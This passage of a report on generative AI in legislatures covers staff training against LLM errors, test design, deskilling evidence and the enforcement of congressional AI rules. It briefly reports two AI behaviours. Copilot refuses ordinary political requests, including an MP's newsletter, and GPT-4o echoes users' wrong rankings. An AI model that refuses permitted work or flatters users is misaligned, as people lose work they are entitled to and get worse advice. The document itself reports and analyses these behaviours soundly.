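Practice may work better than reading. Clerc and colleagues compared 76 pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, judged the LLM's response and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they received a suggested prompt for each of six science problems. Three of the prompts left out information the LLM needed.

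The trained pupils rejected 48.5 per cent of the deficient prompts and 25.6 per cent of the good ones, compared with 33.3 and 20.8 per cent for the untrained pupils. After accepting a deficient prompt, the trained pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, about twice as often as the untrained pupils. The trained pupils' final answers averaged 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3 for the untrained pupils.

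These results are more encouraging than the Estonian ones, because the trained pupils became more critical mainly of the deficient prompts. But the groups did not differ significantly on a standard measure of how well they told deficient prompts from the others. The school timetable, rather than random assignment, determined which classes attended the workshop, so those classes may already have been better at science. The experiment also did not include checking facts against outside sources, which is what a committee clerk most needs to do.

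Training against sycophancy has had a narrower effect. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) describes an experiment with 60 adults who had little experience of chatbots. For each of four imagined survival situations, two before watching training videos and two afterwards, participants ranked items, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. Everyone learned what sycophancy is, then 28 people received general tips on prompting, while the other 32 learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt and to ask for criticism and evidence.

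When participants had received the special training, GPT-4o was less likely to put their wrong items in the same positions on its own list. It still repeated about as many of the wrong items somewhere on the list, and the participants' final rankings did not detectably improve. Koyuturk and colleagues, who call their results preliminary, describe the change as better AI advice. An organiser who tested only the prompts would have agreed, and would not have seen that the decisions did not detectably improve. Because both groups received some training, the experiment cannot show how either version compares with no training.

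### Whether a little knowledge is worse than none

A short course could do harm if people gain confidence faster than competence. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) looked for this pattern among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

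When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most background. In Horowitz and Kahn's interpretation, people with a little knowledge of AI show more automation bias than people with none because they overestimate what they know, a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

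The data only partly support that reading. The switching rates combine responses to good and bad advice, so the people in the middle may have corrected more errors as well as made more. The researchers also measured people's background rather than assigning it. Their scale included whether someone had heard about AI from friends or had programmed, and such people may differ from others in many ways. Only 25 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about experts.

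The risk is still plausible enough to test for. A member who has never used an LLM will probably leave a two-hour introduction with only a little knowledge. Organisers should look at beginners' results separately, because an improvement among experienced staff could hide a decline among beginners.

### How to run a planted-error test

In a planted-error test, reviewers receive texts, some with deliberate errors, and the organiser measures what they catch. Medical researchers have tried this with peer reviewers, whose work is closer to a committee clerk's than solving maths puzzles is. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, sent reviewers at a medical journal papers containing nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a third had no training.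 The reviewers received further papers two to three months after the training and about six months after that.

Before training, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors. Both trained groups later found more than the untrained group, but the benefit was no longer apparent at the last test, according to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open science. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, but all the test papers were faulty, so the trial did not test whether training also leads reviewers to reject more good ones. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

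A legislature could give each person six short memos, three faulty and three sound. A librarian and a legal drafter would write the memos about past inquiries and put one error in each faulty one. One might cite an invented study, another might cite a real source that does not support the claim, and the third might leave out an important argument. Another specialist would then confirm that the other three memos are sound.

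Staff know they are being tested but not how many memos are faulty. They can open the sources and have as much time as they would at work. They either accept each memo or flag it, and they must name the problem in any memo they flag. The organiser counts correct explanations separately, since someone can flag a faulty memo for the wrong reason.

The organiser also needs two sets of memos. Half the staff read set A before the course and set B afterwards, and the other half read them in the opposite order. If everyone read them in the same order, an easier second set could look like progress. Measuring adoption and resistance rates, as Chanda and colleagues did with physicians, would require people to answer before they see the AI's answer, so this method suits short legal questions better than whole memos.

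Nobody should plant errors in live work, because a reviewer may miss one and a committee may rely on it. But people probably look harder when they know they are being tested, and half of the test memos are faulty, probably a far higher share than at work. The results will therefore probably overstate how many errors the same people catch on an ordinary day. As a partial check, a librarian can verify a random sample of citations in committee papers from the months before and after the course.

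### More suspicious or more discerning

Suppose 30 employees take the test before and after a course. In each round, they read 90 faulty and 90 sound memos between them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty memos flagged (detection) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Sound memos flagged (false alarms) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Difference | 30 points | 30 points |

After the training, employees flagged 60% of the faulty memos, up from 40%, but they also flagged 30% of the sound ones, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates is still 30 points, so the employees have become more suspicious without getting better at telling faulty memos from sound ones. If the organiser had used only faulty memos, she would have reported the rise in detection and missed the rise in false alarms.

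Psychologists often measure discernment with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which Clerc and colleagues used as well:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell faulty memos from sound ones. Before the course, *z* is −0.25 for detection and −1.28 for false alarms, so d′, the difference between them, is 1.03. Afterwards, they are 0.25 and −0.52, and d′ is 0.78. Neither measure shows an improvement, and by d′ the employees have become slightly less discerning, because the rise in false alarms from 10 to 30 per cent covers more of the bell curve than the rise in detection from 40 to 60 per cent.

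Training against misinformation faces the same problem. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that an online game designed to help people resist misinformation made them better at telling true Indian news headlines from false ones.

More suspicion can still be worthwhile. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 real memos are faulty. At their pre-course rates, the employees would catch 20 of them and wrongly flag 95 sound memos. At their post-course rates, they would catch 30 and wrongly flag 285, or 19 more unnecessary flags for each additional error caught. A legislature might accept that for legal advice but not for internal notes. It might also get the same result without a course, by telling staff to flag anything they doubt.

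The totals can hide differences between kinds of error. Suppose 27 of the 30 employees flagged the memo with the invented study, 18 flagged the one with the unsupported claim, and nine flagged the one with the missing argument. The total would also be 54, but the next course should then deal mainly with omissions.

### Comparison groups and repeated answers

Even if discernment improves, the course may not be the reason. Staff may do better on the second test because they know the format, or because a scandal over invented references has made them careful. The organiser can allow for this by testing everyone twice and drawing lots to decide which half of the offices takes the course between the tests and which half takes it afterwards.

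Suppose the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate grows from 30 to 45 percentage points in the trained offices and from 30 to 40 in the offices still waiting for training. The course then accounts for about five of the 15 points. Randomizing by office is better than randomizing by individual, because trained employees may share what they have learned with untrained colleagues in the same office.

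The organiser should also report how many people dropped out of each group. In the French school, 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, and 19 other pupils did not finish it. If the weakest reviewers skip the second test, the average will rise even if nobody has learned anything.

Ninety answers from 30 people also contain less information than 90 answers from 90 people. In an extreme case, 18 employees catch all three faulty memos and the other 12 catch none. That makes 54 of 90, but it is really a result of 18 out of 30. A common correction divides the number of answers by

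1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With three answers each and a ρ of 0.3, the 90 answers are worth about 56 independent ones. The margin of error around a detection rate of 60 per cent then grows from about 10 points to 13. A parliament without a statistician can avoid the formula by giving each person one score, detection rate minus false-alarm rate, and comparing the average scores of the two groups.

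Scores depend on the difficulty of the memos as well as the skill of the people reading them. The Estonian students rejected one of ChatGPT's correct answers 44 per cent of the time and another only 14 per cent. If everyone reads the same three sound memos, one confusing memo can distort the false-alarm rate, so it is better to draw each person's six memos from a larger pool.

Most legislatures will have too few staff to detect a modest improvement. With only three memos of each kind, individual scores might have a standard deviation of 50 points. A comparison of 30 trained and 30 untrained employees would then have a margin of error of about 25 points. To reduce this to 10 points, the organiser would need nearly 200 people in each group. She could instead use more memos per person, or several parliaments could run the same test and combine their results.

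### Testing again after several months

A test on the last day of a course measures what people remember that day. Clerc and colleagues waited two days before testing, while the Estonian students started their puzzles right after reading the text. The peer reviewers had lost their advantage by the last test. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* suggests this may mean that reviewers need repeated sessions or a longer course.

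A legislature should therefore test people again after about six months, using memos they have not seen. Offices waiting for training have to stay untrained until then to serve as a comparison group. If six months is too long for them to wait, the organiser can test after three months, but will learn less about how long the benefit lasts.

The AI system may also have changed by then, so the organiser should take the new planted errors from mistakes that reviewers have recently found in real outputs. If the new system rarely invents references, for example, a test full of invented references would measure a skill that matters less.

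### Confidentiality for members and staff

Members do not want to look ignorant in front of rivals or journalists, so a university could run the test without keeping a list of names. It could give each participant a card with a random code, which would be used to match their answers from before and after the course. A printed card is more reliable than asking people to remember an identifier, since two of the 76 trained French pupils gave inconsistent ones.

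The parliament should receive only averages for groups of at least ten, with all parties combined. Members can use their code to look up their own results. Before the test, a lawyer should find out whether freedom-of-information law could force the parliament or the university to release the individual answers. Staff need the same protection from their managers, or they may flag every memo to be safe and make the false-alarm rate meaningless.

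Members seldom check citations themselves, so their version of the test can take ten minutes. They read two short briefings, each with notes on who checked what, and decide which they would use in a debate. In one briefing, nobody has opened the source for the central claim. The other must be sound and properly checked, because otherwise a member who distrusts every briefing would get full marks.

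## Keeping expert judgement alive

A planted-error test needs a librarian and a legal drafter who know the right answers without asking an LLM. If a legislature leaves most of its research and drafting to AI, in ten years it may employ nobody who could write or mark such a test.

### Three ways to lose a skill

An expert's skill can fade when she stops using it. A legal drafter who has let an LLM compare statutes for three years may be slower at comparing them herself, and may miss conflicts she would once have seen. A junior drafter may never learn the skill, because the LLM now does the simple comparisons drafters used to learn on. An institution can lose the skill altogether when the people who have it leave and none of their successors have learned it.

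Experts can practise skills that have faded and teach juniors. But an institution without experts has to recruit them from courts, ministries and law firms, which may have the same shortage.

An institution can lose expert judgement without noticing because its documents still look good. Managers usually judge a research or drafting unit by whether it meets deadlines, how much it produces and how many complaints it receives. An LLM can help with the first two. Complaints may also fall, because readers who can't compare two statutes themselves won't notice a faulty comparison.

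Staff numbers can hide the loss too. Suppose a drafting office has eight qualified drafters and five trainees. Each year one drafter leaves, one trainee qualifies after five years of training, and the office hires a new trainee. Then the office starts using an LLM for first drafts and stops hiring trainees. For five years it still has eight qualified drafters, because the existing trainees qualify one by one, and it saves more on salaries every year. Over the next two years the number falls to six. If the office then starts hiring one trainee a year again, the first will qualify five years later. By then five more drafters will have left, and the office will have two, one of them newly qualified.

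At least one legislature has recognised the danger. Hannah Blythyn, a member of the Welsh Parliament, warned at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025 against weakening people's capacity to think by treating AI as an automatic pilot. Blythyn and Price write in *Report into the Role of Parliament in Shaping the Future* that her parliament's risk register includes the erosion of higher-order thinking. To manage that risk, the parliament would need to know how well its staff work without AI.

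### Endoscopists who worked with and without AI

The most direct evidence that experts' skills can fade comes from Polish clinics. Endoscopists use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 28 years of experience.

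They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards. The difference of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) means one fewer patient with a detected adenoma for about every 17 examined. It remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

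The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study, and it lists seasonal variation, general trends and changes in the patients as other possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Fatigue or haste may also have contributed, since the endoscopists performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI.

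A Norwegian trial was more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. These are the shares of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
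|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed detectably better or worse after AI than before it. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. The experienced group's results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and three of the less experienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. AI also hadn't improved the experienced endoscopists' results, so they may hardly have relied on it.

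Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people stop using AI. This would be good news for a hospital that switches its system off, but a legislature that adopts AI will probably keep using it.

Even a real decline in one skill can be acceptable. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on other tasks instead. They consider this unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. A clerk who no longer formats references by hand may read more submissions, which benefits the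 committee, but she must still be able to trace a claim to its source and notice a missing argument.

The Polish researchers, replying alongside van de Sande and colleagues, say their study offers hypotheses rather than firm conclusions. They also warn that if people's unaided work gets worse after they start using AI, a later comparison of their work with and without it will exaggerate its benefit. A parliament should therefore measure how well its clerks work unaided before it gives them an AI tool.

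### Learning with an AI assistant

A junior's failure to learn is easier to study in an experiment, because researchers can give people something new to learn. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used a particular library (a collection of ready-made code). The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required it. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

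The programmers with AI scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27. The paper reports this as a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer of AI output needs most. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

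Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI by how they used it:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
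| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People chose these habits themselves and the groups are tiny, so the better learners may have been more curious or more able. Still, the table suggests that what people ask an AI system to do may matter as much as whether they use one. Effort alone did not help, since people who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

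Mistakes may explain part of the difference. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Something similar could happen in a drafting office. A trainee who writes a clause that contradicts another section, and has to find out why, learns how the two sections fit together. If an LLM gives her a clause without the contradiction, she may never learn that the sections could conflict.

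The experiment lasted about an hour and did not test what participants remembered later. It also had no group that received help from a human colleague, and such help might have reduced learning too. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of programming experience. They were new only to this library, like an experienced aide who moves from housing policy to fisheries.

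*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026), by Martin-Lopez and colleagues, reports a similar trade-off from an experiment in which 69 students, researchers and developers programmed both with and without AI. With AI, they typically completed more than twice as much of the task, but their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent.

People can also learn from AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still worked faster during system outages than they had before using it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues concluded that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained without it, though the study included only six people.

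Feedback may be one reason for the different results. A call-centre worker tries the suggested answer and hears at once whether it solves the customer's problem, and a trainee endoscopist can look closely at the spot the AI has marked. A legal drafter may wait years for a court to interpret her clause. Any comparison between these jobs and policymaking is uncertain, because none of the studies involved legislators, policy analysts or legal drafters.

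### Skill loss that people do not notice

Macnamara and colleagues (2024) argue that AI assistance may speed up the decay of experts' skills and hinder learners, and that both groups may be unaware of it. An expert whose work with AI is good has little reason to suspect that she would now do worse without it. The article is theoretical, so it explains how unnoticed decay could happen but does not measure how often it does.

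The programmers' experience partly contradicts it. Those who had used AI rated their own learning lower than those who hadn't, and some wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they gave these answers after the quiz, which may have shown them the gaps. A clerk who finishes an AI-assisted briefing goes straight on to the next one. If she took a short quiz on the bill without her notes, she might notice what she hadn't understood.

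Suppose she does notice, and resolves to write more of her briefings herself. Avigail Ferdman's *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2026), another paper that Fourie and colleagues cite, argues that individual discipline will not solve the problem, which lies in how work and institutions are organised. This could apply to a legislature. A clerk who writes her briefings unaided while her colleagues use an LLM will be slower and may look less capable. Her manager will come to expect her colleagues' pace, and the software may offer her a draft before she asks for one.

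Ferdman's argument is also philosophical rather than empirical. If it means that individual habits make no difference, it is hard to reconcile with the programmers' results, since people with the same tool, task and time limit learned very different amounts. But the programmers with good habits lost little by them, because they received the same fee however long they took. A clerk with four briefings due on Thursday has more to lose. An experiment could separate the effects of habits and time pressure by giving several offices the same advice on learning with AI and giving half of them longer deadlines. If only the offices with more time kept their skills, the argument would be much stronger.

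Both explanations support protecting time for unaided work, so a legislature need not wait for that experiment. If the administration tells people to stay in practice but doesn't set aside time for it, the busiest offices will probably be the first to stop.

### How Congress lost its technology analysts

Legislatures lost expertise long before LLMs existed. In 1972, the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely effects of new technologies. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans governed it. Its staff, about 140 people when the office closed, worked with outside experts and produced around 750 reports.

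In 1995, a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink government started with Congress, ending the OTA's funding and cutting House committee staff by about a third. Critics of the OTA said its reports often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform, and that other bodies could do the same work.

Congress continued to receive analysis from the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies, federal agencies, universities, think tanks and lobbyists. It is hard to measure how much of the gap each of them filled. But agencies have an interest in their own programmes and lobbyists in their clients', and committees had fewer people who could judge what they were told. A member could receive as much material about a new technology as before but be less able to tell what to believe.

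Rebuilding the expertise took much longer than removing it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began producing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, 24 years after the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closed.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Congress removed these experts deliberately and in public. A parliament that stops replacing researchers who leave, because an LLM can write the briefings, may never vote on that change. Its members will keep receiving documents in the usual format and under the parliament's name, so they will have less reason to ask who still understands the subject.

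### Councillors with no experts to lose

Many elected representatives have never had experts of their own. In *Smart Support for Councillors*, Nick Clark (2025) argues for giving them AI tools. He works for the New Zealand Initiative, a think tank supported by the chief executives of major New Zealand businesses. Most of the country's councillors are part-time and have little or no staff. In a large city, they may receive 500 to 1,000 pages for each round of meetings, often two or three days in advance. The council's full-time officials write these papers and choose which options to present.

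A councillor who can't examine the papers has to trust the officials. Clark argues that a researcher for every councillor would cost too much, and that AI could help councillors find the main decisions, the missing costs and the awkward questions. Without an AI summary, they would often leave the report unread, and a councillor who has never analysed a transport plan can't lose that skill by relying on AI. Much the same may be true of a parliament in a small country.

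His main example is a real 68-page report on Wellington's transport plan. An AI tool summarised it, listed its weaknesses and suggested questions. But the councillor it helps is imaginary, and nobody tested whether real councillors would have understood the plan better. The weaknesses include missing cost estimates, uncertain timelines and limited public engagement, which someone could suspect in many transport plans without reading them. An experiment could give some councillors the report with an AI tool and others the report alone, then compare how many of the report's real gaps each group found.

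Clark himself warns that councillors who rely on AI too early may never develop the analytical skills they need. Shen and Tamkin describe research in which consultants without a technical background did better technical work with AI but could not sustain the improvement without it. A councillor in that position benefits only while the AI works and is right. She is also poorly equipped to notice its mistakes, just as laypeople did worse than doctors when a diagnostic AI gave them bad advice.

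A councillor can reduce the danger from AI errors by using AI mainly to prepare questions. If an LLM wrongly suggests that a plan has no cost estimate and she asks about it, an official can point her to the estimate on page 41. If she repeats the claim as fact in the debate, she may mislead the whole council. Because this approach relies on officials who know the answer, AI for councillors works best where the council still employs experts. A council that used AI as a reason to dismiss its analysts would lose the people who could correct the AI's errors.

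### Practices that keep skills in use

A legislature that does have experts can keep their skills in use, but this takes time. Suppose a research and drafting unit has ten people who work 16,000 hours a year between them. These are rough costs for the main practices:

| Practice | Amount | Extra hours a year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first position written without AI | 15 minutes for each of 200 important documents | 50 | Tested against wrong advice, with mixed results; not tested for keeping skills |
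| Periodic unaided work | One briefing per person each quarter, taking four hours longer | 160 | Proposed by physicians; the Polish results are discouraging |
| Drafting apprenticeships | Two hours of feedback a week for each of two trainees, for 44 weeks | 176 | Indirect support from the programming experiment |
| A drill without AI tools | Two days a year, each costing everyone three hours | 60 | No trial |
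| A protected research service | A fixed number of posts | The salaries | Historical comparison only |

The first four practices take 446 hours, or just under 3 per cent of the unit's time. Clark reports that, according to early data, staff in an AI trial at New Zealand's Hutt City Council saved an average of 38 minutes a day. If the unit's ten people saved as much over 220 working days, they would gain about 1,390 hours, and the practices would use nearly a third of that. The unit would still need to check AI output in the remaining time.

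Before she opens the AI tool, a researcher writes a first position, which is two or three sentences on what she thinks the answer is and why. This can protect her from wrong advice at the time, though not reliably. She should also save these notes and reread them every few months to help keep her skill. If her first positions have increasingly turned out wrong when compared with the sources, she may be losing touch with the subject.

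Periodic unaided work means doing a whole task without AI, from the search to the final text. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend this for hospitals, along with separate records of how well people perform with and without AI. But after the Polish clinics introduced AI, the endoscopists still did nearly half of their counted examinations without it, and they found adenomas in those examinations less often than before. If AI did cause the decline, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. A colleague should therefore check each unaided briefing and tell its author what she missed.

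The unit also has to make sure that staff do the work without AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, at least a quarter of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, in one study despite an explicit warning. Staff are more likely to cooperate if the deadline allows for slower work and nobody uses the result in an appraisal. A five-minute conversation about why the author chose her sources makes it harder to hand in an LLM's text.

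In a drafting apprenticeship, a trainee first writes the clause herself. An experienced drafter then marks it and explains each change, and the trainee compares it with an LLM's version only after that. While drafting, she may ask the LLM what a term means or how two rules usually interact, as the programmers who asked only about concepts did, but she does not ask it to write or repair the clause. The expert spends time teaching and the trainee produces little for a year or two, so the head of the office should base the number of trainees on how many drafters will leave in the next ten years, not on this year's workload.

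A protected research service has a fixed number of expert posts that managers can't cut just because AI has made the unit faster. Each year, the parliament could publish how many people can do each essential task without AI and how many of them will soon retire. Formal protection has limits, since a board with equal numbers from both parties did not save the OTA. A small parliament also may not be able to afford a specialist in every field. The Kuala Lumpur conference recommended that parliaments develop a shared AI platform, as Blythyn and Price had proposed. Sharing a few legal drafters and analysts as well would do more to preserve skills.

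A drill shows whether the unit can still work without its AI tools, an ability that Fourie and colleagues include in their principle of control. They also warn that AI companies can change their terms without notice, so a parliament may lose a tool without having chosen to. On a day without a sitting, the manager switches off the AI tools at nine o'clock and gives the staff a past bill that none of them worked on. By four, they have to deliver a two-page comparison with existing law and a list of the main arguments. A retired drafter or a colleague from another parliament marks the result.

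The manager also notes where people got stuck. Perhaps only one person knows how to search the old committee papers, or the unit cancelled its subscription to a legal database because the AI tool seemed to make it unnecessary. She can renew a subscription within a week, but if the only person who can still compare the two statutes retires in March, she has to find a trainee now.

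## Leading the change and enforcing the rules

A research manager can organise a drill in which staff work without AI tools, but she can't extend a committee's deadline, pay for another trainee or tell a member how to write a speech. Different people make these decisions, and nobody in a legislature has authority over all of those people.

### Who can give orders and who can only persuade

The details differ between legislatures, but the powers are usually divided roughly like this:

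| Who | What they should do | Whom they can bind | Whom they can only persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presiding officer and bureau | Approve the rules, the budget and the official tools | The administration, and members as far as the rules of procedure allow | Members, on how they prepare their own texts |
| Secretary general | Assign the checking, report errors and costs, withdraw faulty tools | Permanent staff, and anyone who wants an official tool | Members and aides who use their own tools |
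| Party group leaders | Agree on minimum standards with the other groups | The group's own staff | Their members, though often with considerable pressure |
| Committee chairs | Set the time by which papers must arrive, and ask who checked them | The committee's staff, usually through its senior clerk | The other members of the committee |
| Members and their chiefs of staff | Write an office policy and enforce it | Their own staff | Other offices |

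A chamber can bind all its members by changing its rules of procedure, but that takes a majority. The administration has less power, though it can immediately attach conditions to the tools it supplies. For example, an office might get a free licence only after it has trained its staff and named someone to check the outputs.

The IPU's summary for senior parliamentary managers lists resources, compliance and performance monitoring among their responsibilities. A secretary general can manage these for clerks and librarians, but needs political allies to do so for everyone else. IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) quotes a delegate at the Kuala Lumpur conference who saw "a complete disconnect" between politicians and administrative staff. It recommends working groups that include members' offices as well as IT staff and lawyers. As deputy speaker, Annelie Lotriet could redesign the training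 for South Africa's members because her duties include building their capacity. She told Beatriz Rey that members can take courses on their own, but that changing a whole parliament takes political support.

### Rules and penalties in the US Congress

The US House of Representatives introduced an AI policy for its members and staff in August 2024. The Chief Administrative Officer, who runs the House's support services, reviews AI tools for defined uses, and the Committee on House Administration approves them, according to FedScoop's *House announces new AI policy establishing guardrails, approval process*. The House did not release the full policy. The committee gave modest examples of permitted uses: scheduling, translation and transcription.

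By August 2026 congressional staff were using AI much more broadly, to write speeches, sort constituents' letters, draft amendments, suggest hearing witnesses and prepare questions for them. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, which reported these uses, is based on interviews with more than two dozen legislators and staff and on internal policies obtained from both chambers. Both chambers allow Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and made them available to offices in January 2026. About half were in use by the time of the investigation, and House officials had extended the contract.

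House guidance forbids staff from putting constituents' information or other sensitive material into a chatbot, generating deepfakes, or using AI to make personnel decisions. An LLM may help write a bill, but a person must finalise it. Penalties range from losing access to the tools to suspension, dismissal, fines and prison.

Nobody the Post asked knew of either chamber formally disciplining anyone for breaking its AI rules. The Chief Administrative Officer's spokesperson would not comment on possible enforcement, so the House may have disciplined people without disclosing it. Undisclosed discipline would not teach other staff what the rules are.

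Most of the staff the Post interviewed said they did not know the rules. A former senior Republican aide described his office's use of AI as "a free-for-all". Another aide had exported his phone contacts and years of text messages to a personal Claude account and used it to build a database of every reporter he had dealt with. He knew that constituents' data was off limits, but he was unsure about the rest.

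Two dozen interviews are too few to show how many of the thousands of congressional staff are equally unsure, but they do show a weakness in how the House detects violations. It relies largely on staff to report colleagues or themselves. Staff can't report a breach of a rule they don't know, and those who know the rule may keep quiet because the penalties include dismissal.

The official tool may also be too restrictive for political work. Copilot refuses requests to criticise a party or politician, which members' offices do every day. Davies (2026) reports in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* that the same filter stopped a UK MP from writing a newsletter. The Post does not explain why about 3,000 licences are unused, but this filter could be one reason. An aide who uses a private account instead moves the work outside the system that the House can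 monitor.

### The defence-bill amendment

In June 2026 Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would make the Defense Department's activities at the southwestern border a named operation. The amendment's summary on the House Rules Committee's website contained a time of day and the words "Claude responded", because an aide had pasted in a chatbot's answer together with its label. The text was not in the amendment itself, and a corrected version later replaced the summary, according to The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*.

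Luna first wrote that her staff had used AI to check the summary's spelling and grammar, but she also called it an AI summary. These are different uses, because when AI only checks spelling and grammar, the content still comes from the aide. Without a record of what Claude contributed, nobody outside the office can tell which account is right.

Her descriptions of the rules were also unreliable. In Mediaite's *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI*, she says that submitting AI-written legislation is "not legal", but the Post found that House rules allow AI to help write it. She also claimed that legislation is never drafted with AI, because the House's Office of Legislative Counsel writes all bill text and is not allowed to use AI. Two months later, Politico reported that members were sending the Office of Legislative Counsel a growing number of AI-drafted bills, and that it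 was exploring AI itself.

The mistake did little harm because a summary has no legal force. But the summary's first line made no sense, which suggests that nobody read it properly before filing it. Stricter enforcement would not have prevented this, because the aide broke no House rule by using Claude. A colleague would probably have noticed the problem by reading the summary for two minutes.

### Senator Slotkin's office

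Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, worked with her staff on a stricter policy. Staff may use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. They must take AI training and may not upload personal information about constituents or the senator. The office also does unannounced spot checks. Slotkin told the Post that she did not want to ban the newest tools, but did not want "absolute schlock" in her memos either.

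She can impose all this because she employs the people it covers. Her policy also includes checks that can find breaches without anyone confessing, and even a few checks can be effective. Suppose one document in ten breaks the policy and the office checks five at random each month. The chance of finding at least one breach is 41 per cent in the first month (1 − 0.9⁵) and 79 per cent within three months.

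These figures hold only if the checker can recognise a breach, which is difficult when the rule concerns how someone wrote a text. An aide who has Claude write a speech and then changes a third of the sentences may sincerely believe that the speech is his own. The checker should therefore ask for things she can verify, such as the source for a figure or the notes the aide worked from. The policy is also recent, and Slotkin has not published any results.

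Other offices have an incentive to be less strict. A Republican press secretary told the Post that it was unfair that offices with looser rules could produce more opinion articles. She had caught her own press assistant using AI against the office's policy, and dealt with it by talking to her. If each office sets its own standard, the careful ones produce less because of their checks. Party groups therefore have a good reason to agree on a minimum standard for everyone, such as a named person who checks anything an office publishes.

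### Developments since August

Later reports describe little change in enforcement. The Senate's sergeant at arms, who oversees its cybersecurity, allows three chat tools but has not authorised agents, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). Under limits sent to staff in the spring, the approved tools may not search Senate drives, email or shared folders by themselves. These limits are easier to enforce than a ban on "final products" because they apply to the software and do not rely on aides to remember them.

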